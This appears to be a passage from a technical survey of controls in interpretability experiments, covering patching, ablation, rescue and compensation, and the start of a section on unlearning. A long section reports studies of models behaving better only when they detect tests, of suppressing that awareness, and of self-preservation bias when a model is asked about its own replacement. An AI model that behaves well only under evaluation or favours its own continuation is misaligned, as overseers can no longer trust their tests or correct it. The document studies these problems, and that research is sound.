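In six language models with up to a billion parameters, copying only the directions learned with the usual DAS objective had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, copying these directions changed the output, but copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even when the most helpful other part of the sentence was copied with it. Most of these effects were small.

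A larger case comes from a real model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, judging a film review. Copying the verb's whole activation at layer 10 moved the answer 9% as far as swapping the entire review did, but patching only along the learned direction moved it 86% as far. Nearly all of this extra effect disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention of later layers fixed. Patching along the direction had therefore worked mainly through a hidden pathway, by making later positions attend more to the verb.

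Much of the excess arises because the usual objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. In the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation is equivalent to swapping the input, the median learned effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of the swap, depending on the model. When the objective was changed to match the swap's effect, with the same starting directions, the median effect was within 3% of the swap's. This doesn't make the new direction correct, because many directions can have an effect of the right size, and optimising for that size will usually find one of them.

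The whole activation is also an imperfect reference, because the network still combines it with activations from the other run. In Pythia-410m, copying the activations of two words moved the answer about 20% further than swapping the whole sentence did.

### Training patches to look natural

Grant and colleagues change the objective in another way, by penalising unnatural activations directly. For each patch, they collect natural activations that already have the properties the patch is meant to produce. The average of these, h_CL, serves as a target for the patched activation ĥ:

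$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

The first term of the counterfactual latent loss penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as the target. In a language model, adding a small multiple of this loss to the ordinary DAS objective reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange accuracy.

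They then tried a version that covers only the directions DAS identifies as important, and used it alone. The data were synthetic, with ten classes that depended on two coordinates, plus 16 coordinates of noise. Divergence along the two important coordinates fell from 0.032 with the ordinary objective to 0.007 with the new one, and accuracy was above 99% with both. The directions learned with the new objective also worked better on classes not used to train them. Across 30 training runs, lower divergence went with better transfer. But the runs used different objectives, so the benefit may come from something about the new loss other than lower divergence.

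The loss reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The loss also requires natural examples with the right combination of properties, and the language-model dataset contained so few that the team had to generate more. Its target is an average, which raises the same problem as their ReLU example, where the network doesn't classify the average of class A as class A.

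### The same drift, a different result

Researchers can also check for general disturbance by patching elsewhere. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied how Gemma 3 27B produces the confidence it states in its answers. They showed the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They suspected that the model stores its confidence at the line break right after the answer, before it reaches the request for a rating.

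To test this, they took questions on which the model was confident and replaced the representations of the answer's words with averages. Stated confidence fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original activation at a single position and layer. At layer 25, restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the confidence, while restoring the next position, the control, recovered none of it (−1.4%).

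Before the restoration, the activations at both positions had drifted from the originals by the same small amount, with a cosine similarity of 0.999 (1 means the same direction). If any change of this size could raise the stated confidence, restoring the control position should have raised it too. The comparison therefore rules out general disturbance as the explanation, much as removing a random direction can rule it out for an ablation.

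A similarity of 0.999 doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, because similarity measures how far an activation has moved, not whether later layers respond unusually to the move. The value is also weak evidence that the activations were normal, since activations from two ordinary questions typically had a similarity of at least 0.997.

A second experiment by Kumaran and colleagues makes a hidden pathway less likely. They copied the line break's activation from one question to another, leaving both answers intact. When the two questions had different confidence levels, the stated confidence moved towards that of the source. As a sham control, they copied between questions with the same confidence level, which brought in just as much foreign content but produced smaller shifts. Copying at the next position had no such effect. A hidden pathway could explain these results only if it responded to the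 source's confidence, not merely to an activation from the wrong question.

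## How do we know an ablation effect belongs to the part that was ablated?

The usual sham control for an ablation removes something random instead, such as a random direction or the same number of randomly chosen attention heads. If the behaviour survives the sham but not the real ablation, general disruption seems unlikely to explain the loss.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports a clear result with this control. Llama-3.3-70B received 100 requests that conflict mildly with the values developers usually train into models, such as writing a message with an unkind premise. It answered 42 of them with a clarifying question. Jalal-Kamali averaged the activations just before those questions, subtracted the average for the other responses, and ablated the resulting direction at all 80 layers. He used half of the requests to fit the direction and the other half to test it,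 then swapped the halves. The table shows how many of the 50 test requests led to a clarifying question.

| | No ablation | Fitted direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test half | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second test half | 23 | 5 | 23 |

The random ablation still changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses. In the first half, the total drop, L + P, is 12. The random ablation puts P at 2, which leaves 10 for the direction itself. In the second half, the whole drop of 18 is left for the direction.

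### A random direction holds very little

This subtraction assumes that both ablations disturbed the model equally. Usually the random one disturbs it much less. Ablating a direction v (with length one) by setting the activation's position along it to zero removes (v·h)² from the squared length of the activation h. Now take d directions at right angles to each other, where d is the number of values in the activation. Together they account for all of it:

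$$(v_1 \cdot h)^2 + (v_2 \cdot h)^2 + \dots + (v_d \cdot h)^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2$$

If activations are randomly oriented, no direction is favored, so each holds on average 1/d of an activation's squared length, where d is the model's width. For both models in *Steering the Language Axis*, d is 2,048 and the share is about 0.05%. For Llama-3.3-70B, d is 8,192 and the share is about 0.012%. A typical activation at the layer where Jalal-Kamali fitted the direction had a length of 12.1, so removing a random direction would move it by only about 0.13.

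The two ablations may have removed different amounts, even though Jalal-Kamali gave both directions the same length. The random ablation changed most of the texts, but that doesn't show that it removed as much as the other ablation. The model always picked the most likely next word, so a tiny shift could change its choice between two words that were almost equally likely, and the rest of the text would then follow from a different beginning.

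*Written Once, Read Differently*, a study of how a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, shows how much more activation variance a fitted direction can hold than a random one. The study divided the variance along each direction by the average variance per direction, so a random direction should score about 1. In Gemma-2-27B, the random direction scored 0.9 and the fitted one 62.9. In the other instruction-tuned models, the fitted direction scored between 1.8 and 22.8. The study used mean ablation, in which the average squared change to the activation equals the variance along the direction. On ordinary text, ablating the fitted direction in Gemma-2-27B therefore made an average squared change about 70 times as large as ablating the random one.

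The random control left 94% of the influence between answers intact in this model, while the fitted ablation left none. But the fitted ablation also multiplied the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 15.4 and lowered its MMLU score by 23 points. A model this badly damaged might lose many behaviours. The random ablation was much smaller, so it can't show whether the influence disappeared because of this general damage.

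A second experiment in the same study addresses this better than the random direction. Many transformers direct much of their attention to the first token, and much of the damage came from changing the activation there. When the ablation skipped the first token, Gemma-2-27B's perplexity rose by only 10% and its MMLU score fell by only 1.7 points, but the influence between answers still disappeared completely. The effect therefore did not depend on most of the general damage.

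### Matching the size of the disturbance

A fairer control changes the activations as much as the real ablation does. One way is to record how far the ablation moves each activation, then push that activation equally far in a random direction. *Steering the Language Axis* used such pushes as a control for steering, which adds a direction to the activations instead of removing it. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, steering raised the share of Chinese characters in responses to English text from 0 to 99.4%, while random pushes of the same size raised it to 2.7%.

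The paper's ablations needed another control, because this one doesn't cover them. Ablating the language direction in Qwen's final layer cut the share of Chinese from 89% to 18%, and the paper concludes that the model falls back on English once it loses the signal for Chinese. But that layer is also fragile, and steering there made the output collapse into repetition. In the smaller model Llama-3.2-1B, random pushes in the late layers partly changed the output language.

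Random pushes can also be too disruptive. Natural activations vary little in most directions, so a large push in a random one may produce activations unlike any the network has encountered. It would be better to remove another direction along which natural activations vary about as much as they do along the ablated one.

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, came close to this. An audio language model attaches a speech module to a text model, and they wanted to know which of the two its refusals of spoken requests depend on. Their score compares the model's tendency to begin with words that typically open a refusal with its tendency to begin with words that open an answer. They fitted a direction to the difference between harmful and harmless requests. As a strict control, they also fitted directions to the difference between two groups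 of harmless requests. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Omni, where the score was 6.85 before any ablation.

| Direction removed | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Fitted to harmful and harmless requests | −7.10 |
| Random | at most 0.02 in size |
| Fitted to two groups of harmless requests | 0.47 in size on average, 1.89 at most |
| Fitted again, with naturally worded harmless requests | −1.79 |

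In the strict control, directions fitted to a contrast without any harmful requests had over 20 times the effect of random ones. The main effect was far larger than either. But the direction that produced it was fitted to templated harmless requests and naturally worded harmful ones, so it partly captured the difference in wording. With naturally worded harmless requests, the effect fell to 1.79, slightly less than the largest value from the strict control, though the comparison is rough because the prompts differed. Random directions had almost no effect, so 1.79 would have looked conclusive if they had been the only control. Foo and Lee call the strict control ambiguous under the rule they had set in advance, and they don't interpret the direction as purely about harm.

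### Lesions that anything can undo

A random control can also show that an effect isn't specific to the direction removed, as it did for the artificial language disorders in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*. The paper's full set had 54 lesions, each a group of switched-off attention heads. Removing the direction tied to the lesion undid 53 of them, but removing a random direction undid 50 or 51, depending on which of three was used. A random direction holds very little of an activation, so these lesions must have been easy to disturb.

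The way the researchers found the lesions probably explains this. Their search switched off heads until a classifier gave the target disorder a probability above 50%, then restored every head it could without the probability falling back to 50%. A small change may be enough to stop a lesion trimmed this way from producing the target disorder. The disorder also counted as "undone" if the text merely stopped looking like it. Of the 53 answers that the lesion's own direction changed in this way, 52 were scrambled text, not normal speech.

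Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, matched their lesions more carefully. They set randomly chosen weights to zero in five models with about a billion parameters each, then used a language model to check the resulting text for 21 symptoms of language disorders. They wanted to know whether damaging attention causes different symptoms from damaging the feed-forward (MLP) blocks, or whether one kind of lesion is just more severe.

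Their first control placed the same number of zeros at random. Targeted lesions made one model's responses shorter and less varied, while random lesions did not. But scattered zeros, like a random direction, may do less damage than the same number concentrated in one place.

So they also matched lesions by their effects. In two of the models, they paired each feed-forward lesion with an attention lesion in the same layer, choosing the one closest to it in how much it changed the next-word probabilities and the final activation. The typical pair differed by only 5–7% on each measure. The symptom profiles of the 96 pairs still differed by a median of 27.2 percentage points, using a distance that combines all the symptoms.

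This makes it less likely that severity explains the contrast, but 27.2 is hard to interpret alone. Each profile is based on only about 20 prompts, and a distance can't be negative, so two equally severe attention lesions would also differ. Comparing such pairs would give the missing baseline. The team's average over 360 combinations of model, layer and severity is better evidence, because much of the noise cancels out. In that average, the profiles differed by 3.73 points, and shuffling the component labels almost never produced a difference that large. The difference was 3.25 points when the team matched lesions by output length and 4.60 when they matched them by number of symptoms.

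### Running the autoencoder without removing anything

Some ablations require adding a component to the model, and that component can affect the results by itself. To ablate a sparse autoencoder feature, researchers set it to zero before the autoencoder reconstructs the activation. The reconstruction is never perfect, even when no feature is changed. Suppose a model scores 80% normally, 70% with the autoencoder running and no feature changed, and 68% with one feature set to zero. Of the 12-point drop from the normal score, 10 points come from the reconstruction and only 2 from ablating the feature.

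Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, therefore took the run with no feature changed as their baseline. They also ran the autoencoder with an equal number of random features at zero. They were looking for features that detect grammatical errors, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where one sentence is correct and the other isn't. Their candidates were the features that responded most strongly to the incorrect sentences. Removing a real error detector should meet three conditions:

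- It makes incorrect sentences more probable, by more than removing random features does.
- It leaves correct sentences almost unchanged.
- It raises the probability of incorrect sentences more than that of correct ones.

Most of the 13 kinds of error met the first condition in most of the six models. Only one kind, in GPT-2, met all three conditions with statistically significant results.

In a test of subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, removing the candidate error detectors raised the log-probability of incorrect sentences by 0.263, while removing random features lowered it by 0.021. But removing the candidates also raised the log-probability of correct sentences by 0.229, so they were hardly error detectors. A random control can show that an effect depends on which part was removed, but showing what that part does takes other test cases, such as the correct sentences here.

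Ablating equal numbers of features doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance here either. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are at zero for any given word, so setting them to zero changes nothing. Hardy and Padó drew their random features from those with some difference in activity between the two kinds of sentence. This helps, but the candidates were chosen for having the largest differences. Random features that are as active as the candidates would be a stricter control.

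### Putting the part back

If an ablation stopped a behaviour by removing something, restoring it should bring the behaviour back. Foo and Lee tried this on the direction in Qwen2.5-Omni. They recorded the activation's position along the direction at the end of the prompt, ablated the direction, and added the recorded value back. They measured recovery as

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{S_{\text{restored}} - S_{\text{ablated}}}{S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{ablated}}}$$

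where S is the score, so 0 means that nothing came back and 1 means that everything did. The average recovery was 0.950. It was 0.000 when they used a random coordinate instead.

A perfect rescue is trivial if researchers restore exactly what they removed at every position, because this brings back the original activations and therefore the original output. Foo and Lee's test is more informative because they recorded only one number per prompt, and adding it at all positions recovered most of the effect. The random coordinate is a weaker comparison than it looks, because it is usually close to zero and adding it changes little.

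Rescue doesn't show why the ablation worked, because restoring the original value both brings back the lost information and removes any unfamiliar value the ablation introduced. Restoring only the average value, which amounts to mean ablation, can separate these two explanations, as it did for the registers of the vision transformers.

Restoring an ablated part should count as a recovery only if it brings back the original behaviour. In the study of artificial language disorders, the researchers switched the heads of a lesion back on one at a time. For the median lesion, 83% of the heads undid the disorder when restored alone. But the classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as scrambled text and only 13% as normal speech, so restoring a head mostly replaced one abnormal behaviour with another.

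### When the ablation changes nothing

An ablation can have no effect even though the part matters, sometimes because another part compensates for its loss. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes this as a case of what philosophers call preemption, in which the working part keeps its backup from contributing. Researchers have found attention heads that act as backups in this way, and McGrath and colleagues (2023) named a similar response between layers the Hydra effect.

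The size of the compensation is the difference between what a part contributes directly and what the model loses without it. If a head adds 3 to the score of the right word but ablating it lowers the score by only 1, later parts have made up the other 2. Researchers can measure the head's own contribution by holding the later parts' outputs at their original values during the ablation.

A network can compensate for an ablation even without a backup part. Many networks rescale each activation to a standard length before the next layer uses it. Suppose the ablated part holds 36% of an activation's squared length and lies at right angles to the rest. Removing it leaves 64% of the squared length, which is 80% of the length, so the rescaling multiplies what remains by 1.25. Anything left in the activation that favours the same answer as the ablated part then counts for 25% more.

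Compensation could explain a result from Foo and Lee. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, harmful and harmless requests could be told apart almost perfectly from the activations, but ablating the direction there changed the score by only −0.10. Ablating the directions at layers 8 to 15 together changed it by −6.01, while ablating random directions at the same layers did almost nothing. Later layers may have restored what the single ablation removed. But as Foo and Lee point out, layer 15 has a large effect of its own, and so does layer 14, at −2.51. Ablating only the directions at layers 8 to 13 together would be a cleaner test because it leaves out both of those layers.

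The remaining parts can also counteract the ablated part, which makes its effect look larger than the whole behaviour. In some of the models in *Written Once, Read Differently*, ten attention heads carried up to 144% of the influence of one answer on the next. Switching them off reversed the influence instead of ending it, so other heads must normally reduce it.

Overdetermination is a different problem, in which two causes are active at once and either alone would produce the effect. Mueller uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. In a network, suppose a unit outputs the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. If both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to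 0.

Researchers can ablate parts in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 156 components of GPT-2 small that Li and Janson ablated one at a time form 12,090 pairs, and larger groups soon become too numerous to test. Mueller suggests searching step by step for groups that matter together, and activating a normally inactive part to see whether the behaviour appears. However, activating a part can produce the behaviour through a hidden pathway.

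Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. More often, several causes of the same output add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. *Steering the Language Axis* suggests some redundancy, because models could still write in the target language after losing the main direction for it, especially in Spanish. But removing a direction can also have no effect because the researchers removed it before the model had settled on a language, or because later layers wrote it back.

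Sometimes an ablation removes only part of its target's influence, or almost none of it. When *Written Once, Read Differently* ablated the shared direction at only one position and one layer, 16–88% of the influence remained, depending on the model, because later positions had already read part of it. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) found that a standard ablation hardly affected its target in some models because the direction overlapped too much with what ordinary activations have in common.

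Foo and Lee discarded one of their own results for a similar reason. Removing a direction inside the speech module left the score unchanged, but only 2–3% of the removed component survives the processing at the end of that module, so the text model received almost the same input as before. They also checked that the score could respond to changes in the speech module's output. Setting the entire output to zero lowered the score by 4.7 on a sample of 16 recordings. Removing a single direction where the module meets the text model changed it by only 0.013, and removing 16 directions changed it by 0.14. The model was clearly using the audio, so the small effects suggest only that those particular directions matter little.

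## What is shown when a model behaves worse after its awareness of being tested is suppressed?

Language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and a model that behaved well only in tests would pass all of them. To check for this, developers find a pattern in the model's activations that indicates it has detected a test, suppress that pattern, and run the safety tests again. If the model now behaves worse, they infer that some of its good behaviour depended on detecting the test.

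This inference assumes that the suppression affects behaviour only by changing whether the model classifies the situation as a test. The suppressed pattern may also have other functions, such as helping the model refuse harmful requests.

### Suppression in system cards

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes experiments that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic ran them on honeypots, which tempt the model to misbehave, and on longer simulated audits, using random vectors as a control. According to Baek, Li and colleagues' summary in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), the model had almost never misbehaved in ordinary tests but had often recognised them as tests, and it misbehaved more once Anthropic suppressed that awareness.

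Later cards reported smaller or more selective effects. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes Anthropic as finding modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour in that model. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, according to an online summary, *Evaluation Awareness*. In Claude Opus 4.7, whose card came out later that month, deception rose more than it had in earlier models.

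One would expect the Mythos Preview result if awareness of tests mainly makes a model refuse more, but also if the suppression had simply weakened refusals. Comparing the result with those from random vectors wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

### Fixing 5,000 neurons

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to separate these explanations. (This is not the Feng who criticised unlearning evaluations.) The University of Tokyo team studied QwQ-32B and three versions of OLMo 3, all of which write out their reasoning. A neuron here is a single number inside an MLP block, and each model has about 1.8 million of them. The team:

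1. collected reasoning in which the model voiced a suspicion that it was in a test;
2. compared each neuron's values in those sentences with its values in the rest of the same reasoning;
3. ranked the neurons by the size of the difference;
4. fixed the top ones at their average from the other sentences, for the whole prompt and response.

Fixing 5,000 neurons cut the share of responses that voiced test awareness from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4% in the main experiments. Fixing the same number of random neurons in each layer had little effect. Scores on science, maths and instruction-following questions didn't fall much.

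Fixing 10,000 neurons also lowered QwQ-32B's refusal rate on SorryBench, a set of 440 harmful requests, from 59.7% to 54.0%. But on AgentHarm, which asks models to carry out harmful tasks with tools, fixing 1,000 neurons removed most of the spoken awareness and left refusals almost unchanged. Fixing more neurons kept spoken awareness near zero while refusals continued to fall. The loss of spoken awareness can't explain this further fall, although a loss of unspoken awareness might.

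### Three routes to fewer refusals

Feng and colleagues distinguish three ways in which fixing these neurons could reduce refusals:

- The reasoning no longer mentions a test, and the model bases its answer partly on that reasoning.
- The model is less aware of the test internally, whatever it writes.
- The neurons push activations directly towards refusal, and fixing them weakens that push.

To isolate the direct push, the team found a refusal direction for each layer. This is the difference between the average activation for prompts the model mostly refuses and the average for those it mostly answers. They then fixed the same neurons but left the MLP block's output along this direction alone. If o is the normal output, Δ the change caused by fixing the neurons, and r the refusal direction (with length one), the new output is

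$$o + \Delta - (r^{\top}\Delta)\,r$$

Spoken awareness stayed near zero, and about half of the lost refusals came back.

Call the refusal rate A with no intervention, B with the neurons fixed, and C with the neurons fixed but the refusal component preserved. The total change is then

$$B - A = (B - C) + (C - A)$$

B − C is the share due to the direct push, because the two interventions differ only in that component. The team split C − A by whether the original response had voiced awareness. If it had, they attributed the change to the missing text. If it hadn't, there was no such text to lose, so they attributed the change to unspoken awareness and any other internal effects.

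With 10,000 neurons fixed, A is 59.7%, B is 54.0% and C is 57.3%. The direct push therefore accounts for 3.3 of the 5.7 points lost. Of the remaining 2.4 points, about 0.2 come from responses that had voiced awareness and 2.2 from those that hadn't. The table gives each share of the fall, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Neurons fixed | Fall in refusals | Missing text | Unspoken awareness and other changes | Direct push |
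|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

The missing text explains little, and even that share is an upper bound because these responses also lost unspoken awareness. Chance may also have inflated the share. The team selected responses that had voiced awareness, and over 90% of them were refusals, so new attempts at the same requests would probably contain fewer refusals even without an intervention.

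The middle column is an upper bound on unspoken awareness, since it includes every other effect of fixing the neurons. Refusal probably isn't confined to a single direction per layer, and the column also includes any part of it that lies outside that direction.

The direct push is less clearly a side effect. If the neurons push towards refusal only when the model detects signs of a test, the push would be absent in ordinary use, and the refusals lost by suppressing it did depend on the test. If the neurons respond to harmful requests in any setting, suppression removes refusals that real users would have met. The split shows how suppressing the neurons reduced refusals, but not which of these is true. Comparing the neurons' push on the same harmful requests with and without signs of a test would help settle this.

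### What the random control missed

Feng and colleagues also compared refusals on only those requests where QwQ-32B voiced no awareness of being tested, either normally or with the chosen neurons fixed. Fixing 30,000 of these neurons lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random ones lowered them to 54.5%. General disruption therefore accounts for 2 of the 10 points and the choice of neurons for the other 8, but suppressing test awareness didn't necessarily cause that 8-point drop.

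The side effects P can be split into general disruption G and the loss of another function O that the same neurons support:

$$S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}} = L + G + O$$

A random control estimates G. Subtracting it leaves L + O, so the control can work perfectly and the result can still be confounded.

Random neurons are a poor way to find O because few of them overlap with the refusal direction. Neurons strongly aligned with that direction were 4.1 to 6.5 times as common among the awareness neurons as among matched random ones, but they were still rare, at 111 of the top 30,000. The team also traced one awareness neuron's output to the words it makes more likely, which included "refuse" and "avoid".

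Steering can have the same problem. The team also steered QwQ-32B away from test awareness with a direction built from 16 pairs of prompts, such as one about talking to a real user and one about talking to an AI evaluator. On AgentHarm, refusals fell from 31.0% to 23.1%, but spoken awareness fell only from 14.0% to 11.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Anyone looking only at refusals would have concluded that the model had been behaving well for the test.

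The random control did reveal a problem with another measurement, a probe the team built to estimate unspoken awareness. The probe is a direction that separates test-like from ordinary text. On prompts without any reasoning, holding 30,000 awareness neurons fixed lowered the probe's score by 1.98, but holding random neurons fixed lowered it by 1.07. So about half of that apparent loss of awareness could be general disruption.

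### Different kinds of awareness

Even if suppression affected only a model's awareness of being tested, the result could be hard to interpret, because models suspect different kinds of test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) collected 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts that often made it suspect a test. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it voiced no suspicion, 42.6% when it thought the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it thought the user was testing its safety.

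If these differences were causal, removing suspicion of an ability test from 10% of responses would lower refusals by about 0.8 points, while removing suspicion of a safety test from the same share would lower them by 4.5 points. A developer who reported only how much awareness had fallen would hide this difference.

Steering away from awareness also changed the kinds of suspicion the model expressed. Among responses where it still said it suspected a test, the share that mentioned neither ability nor safety rose from 18.5% to 41.9%. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about each kind of test into the model's reasoning and report a causal effect. But their results section says the safety sentences raised compliance, while their discussion implies they lowered it, so the experiment is hard to use as evidence.

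Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested doesn't always make its behaviour worse. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a company should replace one AI system with a better-scoring one. Each model answered once as the current system and once as the replacement, and the team counted how often it favoured itself in both roles. For Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, the rate was 56.7% normally and 56.2% after suppression, and the team saw no sign that the model had been hiding its bias.

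However, only 0.8% of its outputs had mentioned a test, so there was little stated awareness to suppress. Steering the other way raised mentions to 5.2% and lowered the bias to 39.9%. This could mean that awareness restrains the model, but the bias fell by almost 17 points while mentions rose by about 4, so most of the change must have come in responses that never mentioned a test. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, steering in either direction lowered the average rate, but the rate varied so much between runs that this may be noise.

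A change in awareness also doesn't show what motivates a model. Researchers who run these tests often worry that a model is scheming, or hiding bad goals from its evaluators. Baek and colleagues argue that it may instead be trying to give researchers what they seem to want. They told GPT-OSS-20B to add type hints, a kind of label, to its Python code if it suspected a test. They then measured how well the presence of type hints distinguished prompts in a researcher's style from prompts in an ordinary user's. Strengthening features related to flattery improved this about as much as strengthening features related to scheming. They didn't suppress anything, so this is only indirect evidence about suppression, but it suggests that features with quite different meanings can produce the same change in awareness.

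### A model with a marker

Researchers usually can't check whether suppression worked, because they can't tell when a model suspects a test without saying so. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to signal this suspicion. (A model organism is a model trained to have a property researchers want to study.) The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained the model to keep the sign in its answers but stop discussing tests in its reasoning.

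The table shows how often the sign appeared when the system prompt identified the model as a member of that family. WildChat contains real users' conversations. The steering used the same 16 pairs of prompts as the Tokyo team's comparison.

| Questions | No further change | Told it is a test | Told it is not a test | Steered towards "test" | Steered towards "deployment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
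| MMLU (knowledge) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 100.0% | 79.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 37.5% | 0.9% |

Steering towards deployment nearly removed the sign of test awareness where it was already rare, but left it in most answers to obvious exam questions. A model that behaves the same after such steering may therefore still detect that it is being tested.

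The team also tried to predict the sign from earlier activations, using ten probes and two other kinds of method. They scored each on how well it separated answers with the sign from answers without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best version of each kind had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four benchmarks. The steering direction scored 0.49, no better than chance. So a direction can change whether the sign appears without being a usable measure of whether the model suspects a test.

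The sign is an imperfect indicator of whether the model suspects a test. It appears mostly in response to exam-like questions, and across prompts it was slightly less common where the original model had been suspicious of the user's intent, which is the kind of suspicion that matters most for harmful requests. In one set of tasks where the model acts as an agent, the sign appeared in only 0.4% of responses even when the prompt announced a test.

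It also can't show whether suppression damages refusals. A better check would use two trained models, one that refuses only when it suspects a test and one that refuses regardless. Suppression should reduce refusals in the first model but not in the second. Donnelly and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that covers part of this. Hua and colleagues trained a model to write type hints only in tests, and steering it towards deployment reduced the hints even though signs of a test remained.

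### Why keep suppressing it?

One alternative to suppression is to read the model's reasoning, but this misses any awareness the model doesn't write down. Donnelly and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute finding that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%), but mentioned them less often without being asked (2.3% against 11.0%).

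Models that are told they are in real use often still class the conversation as a test. In Baek and colleagues' study, they did so in 15–55% of conversations. Telling the marker model that it was not in a test worked far better than steering, but that model had learned an explicit rule about tests in training, so this may work less well on other models.

Suppression can greatly reduce how often a model mentions being tested. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem cut the share of QwQ's responses that voiced test awareness from 17.7% to 0.81% on their own test prompts.

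If suppression weakens refusals as a side effect, it makes a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use, which can cause a false alarm but is less likely to hide a real problem. A small change after suppression is therefore fairly reassuring, provided the model was aware of the test beforehand and suppression removed most of that awareness. The Nemotron result does not meet the first condition, and the marker model's exam answers do not meet the second. Suppression could also have other side effects that make a model more cautious and hide a problem.

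Feng and colleagues still recommend suppression for adjusting safety scores, as long as evaluators preserve the refusal component. Preserving it would probably underestimate the effect of awareness if the direct push toward refusal depends on the model suspecting a test. Running the test both with and without preserving the component would give a range, which reflects the uncertainty better than either number alone.

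Developers need an estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that this awareness had only modest effects so far. In November, the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) pointed out that the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives hardly any estimate of the effect. Anthropic's analysis of that model's activations linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Those figures don't show whether the model would have chosen better or worse without the awareness, which a suppression test could at least begin to estimate.

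## Can damage from unlearning be mistaken for forgetting?

Suppressing a model's awareness of tests changes its activations during a run, while unlearning changes its weights. Researchers usually judge unlearning by the forget score, the model's performance on questions about the forget set. Unlearning can lower this score just by breaking the model's ability to answer.

### How the main methods work

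A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and ordinary training makes the words of the training text more probable. Gradient ascent reverses this for the forget set. If π_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the answer y after the prompt x, gradient ascent minimises

$$E[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

over the forget set. This has no lower limit, so training never reaches a point where it has done enough. It also keeps pushing hardest where little is left to remove, because the slope of log p is 1/p, which grows as p shrinks. A variant called GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, cite evidence that the ascent term tends to dominate.

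Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows down as it succeeds. It minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,E\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where π₀ is the model before unlearning and β controls how fast the method eases off. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the factor is 1 and the two methods agree. With β = 1, an answer that has fallen to a tenth of its original probability gets a factor of only 0.18.

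Representation misdirection works on activations instead of answers. Its best-known version, RMU, picks a layer and trains the model to minimise

$$\alpha_f\, E\lVert h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha_r\, E\lVert h_\theta(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

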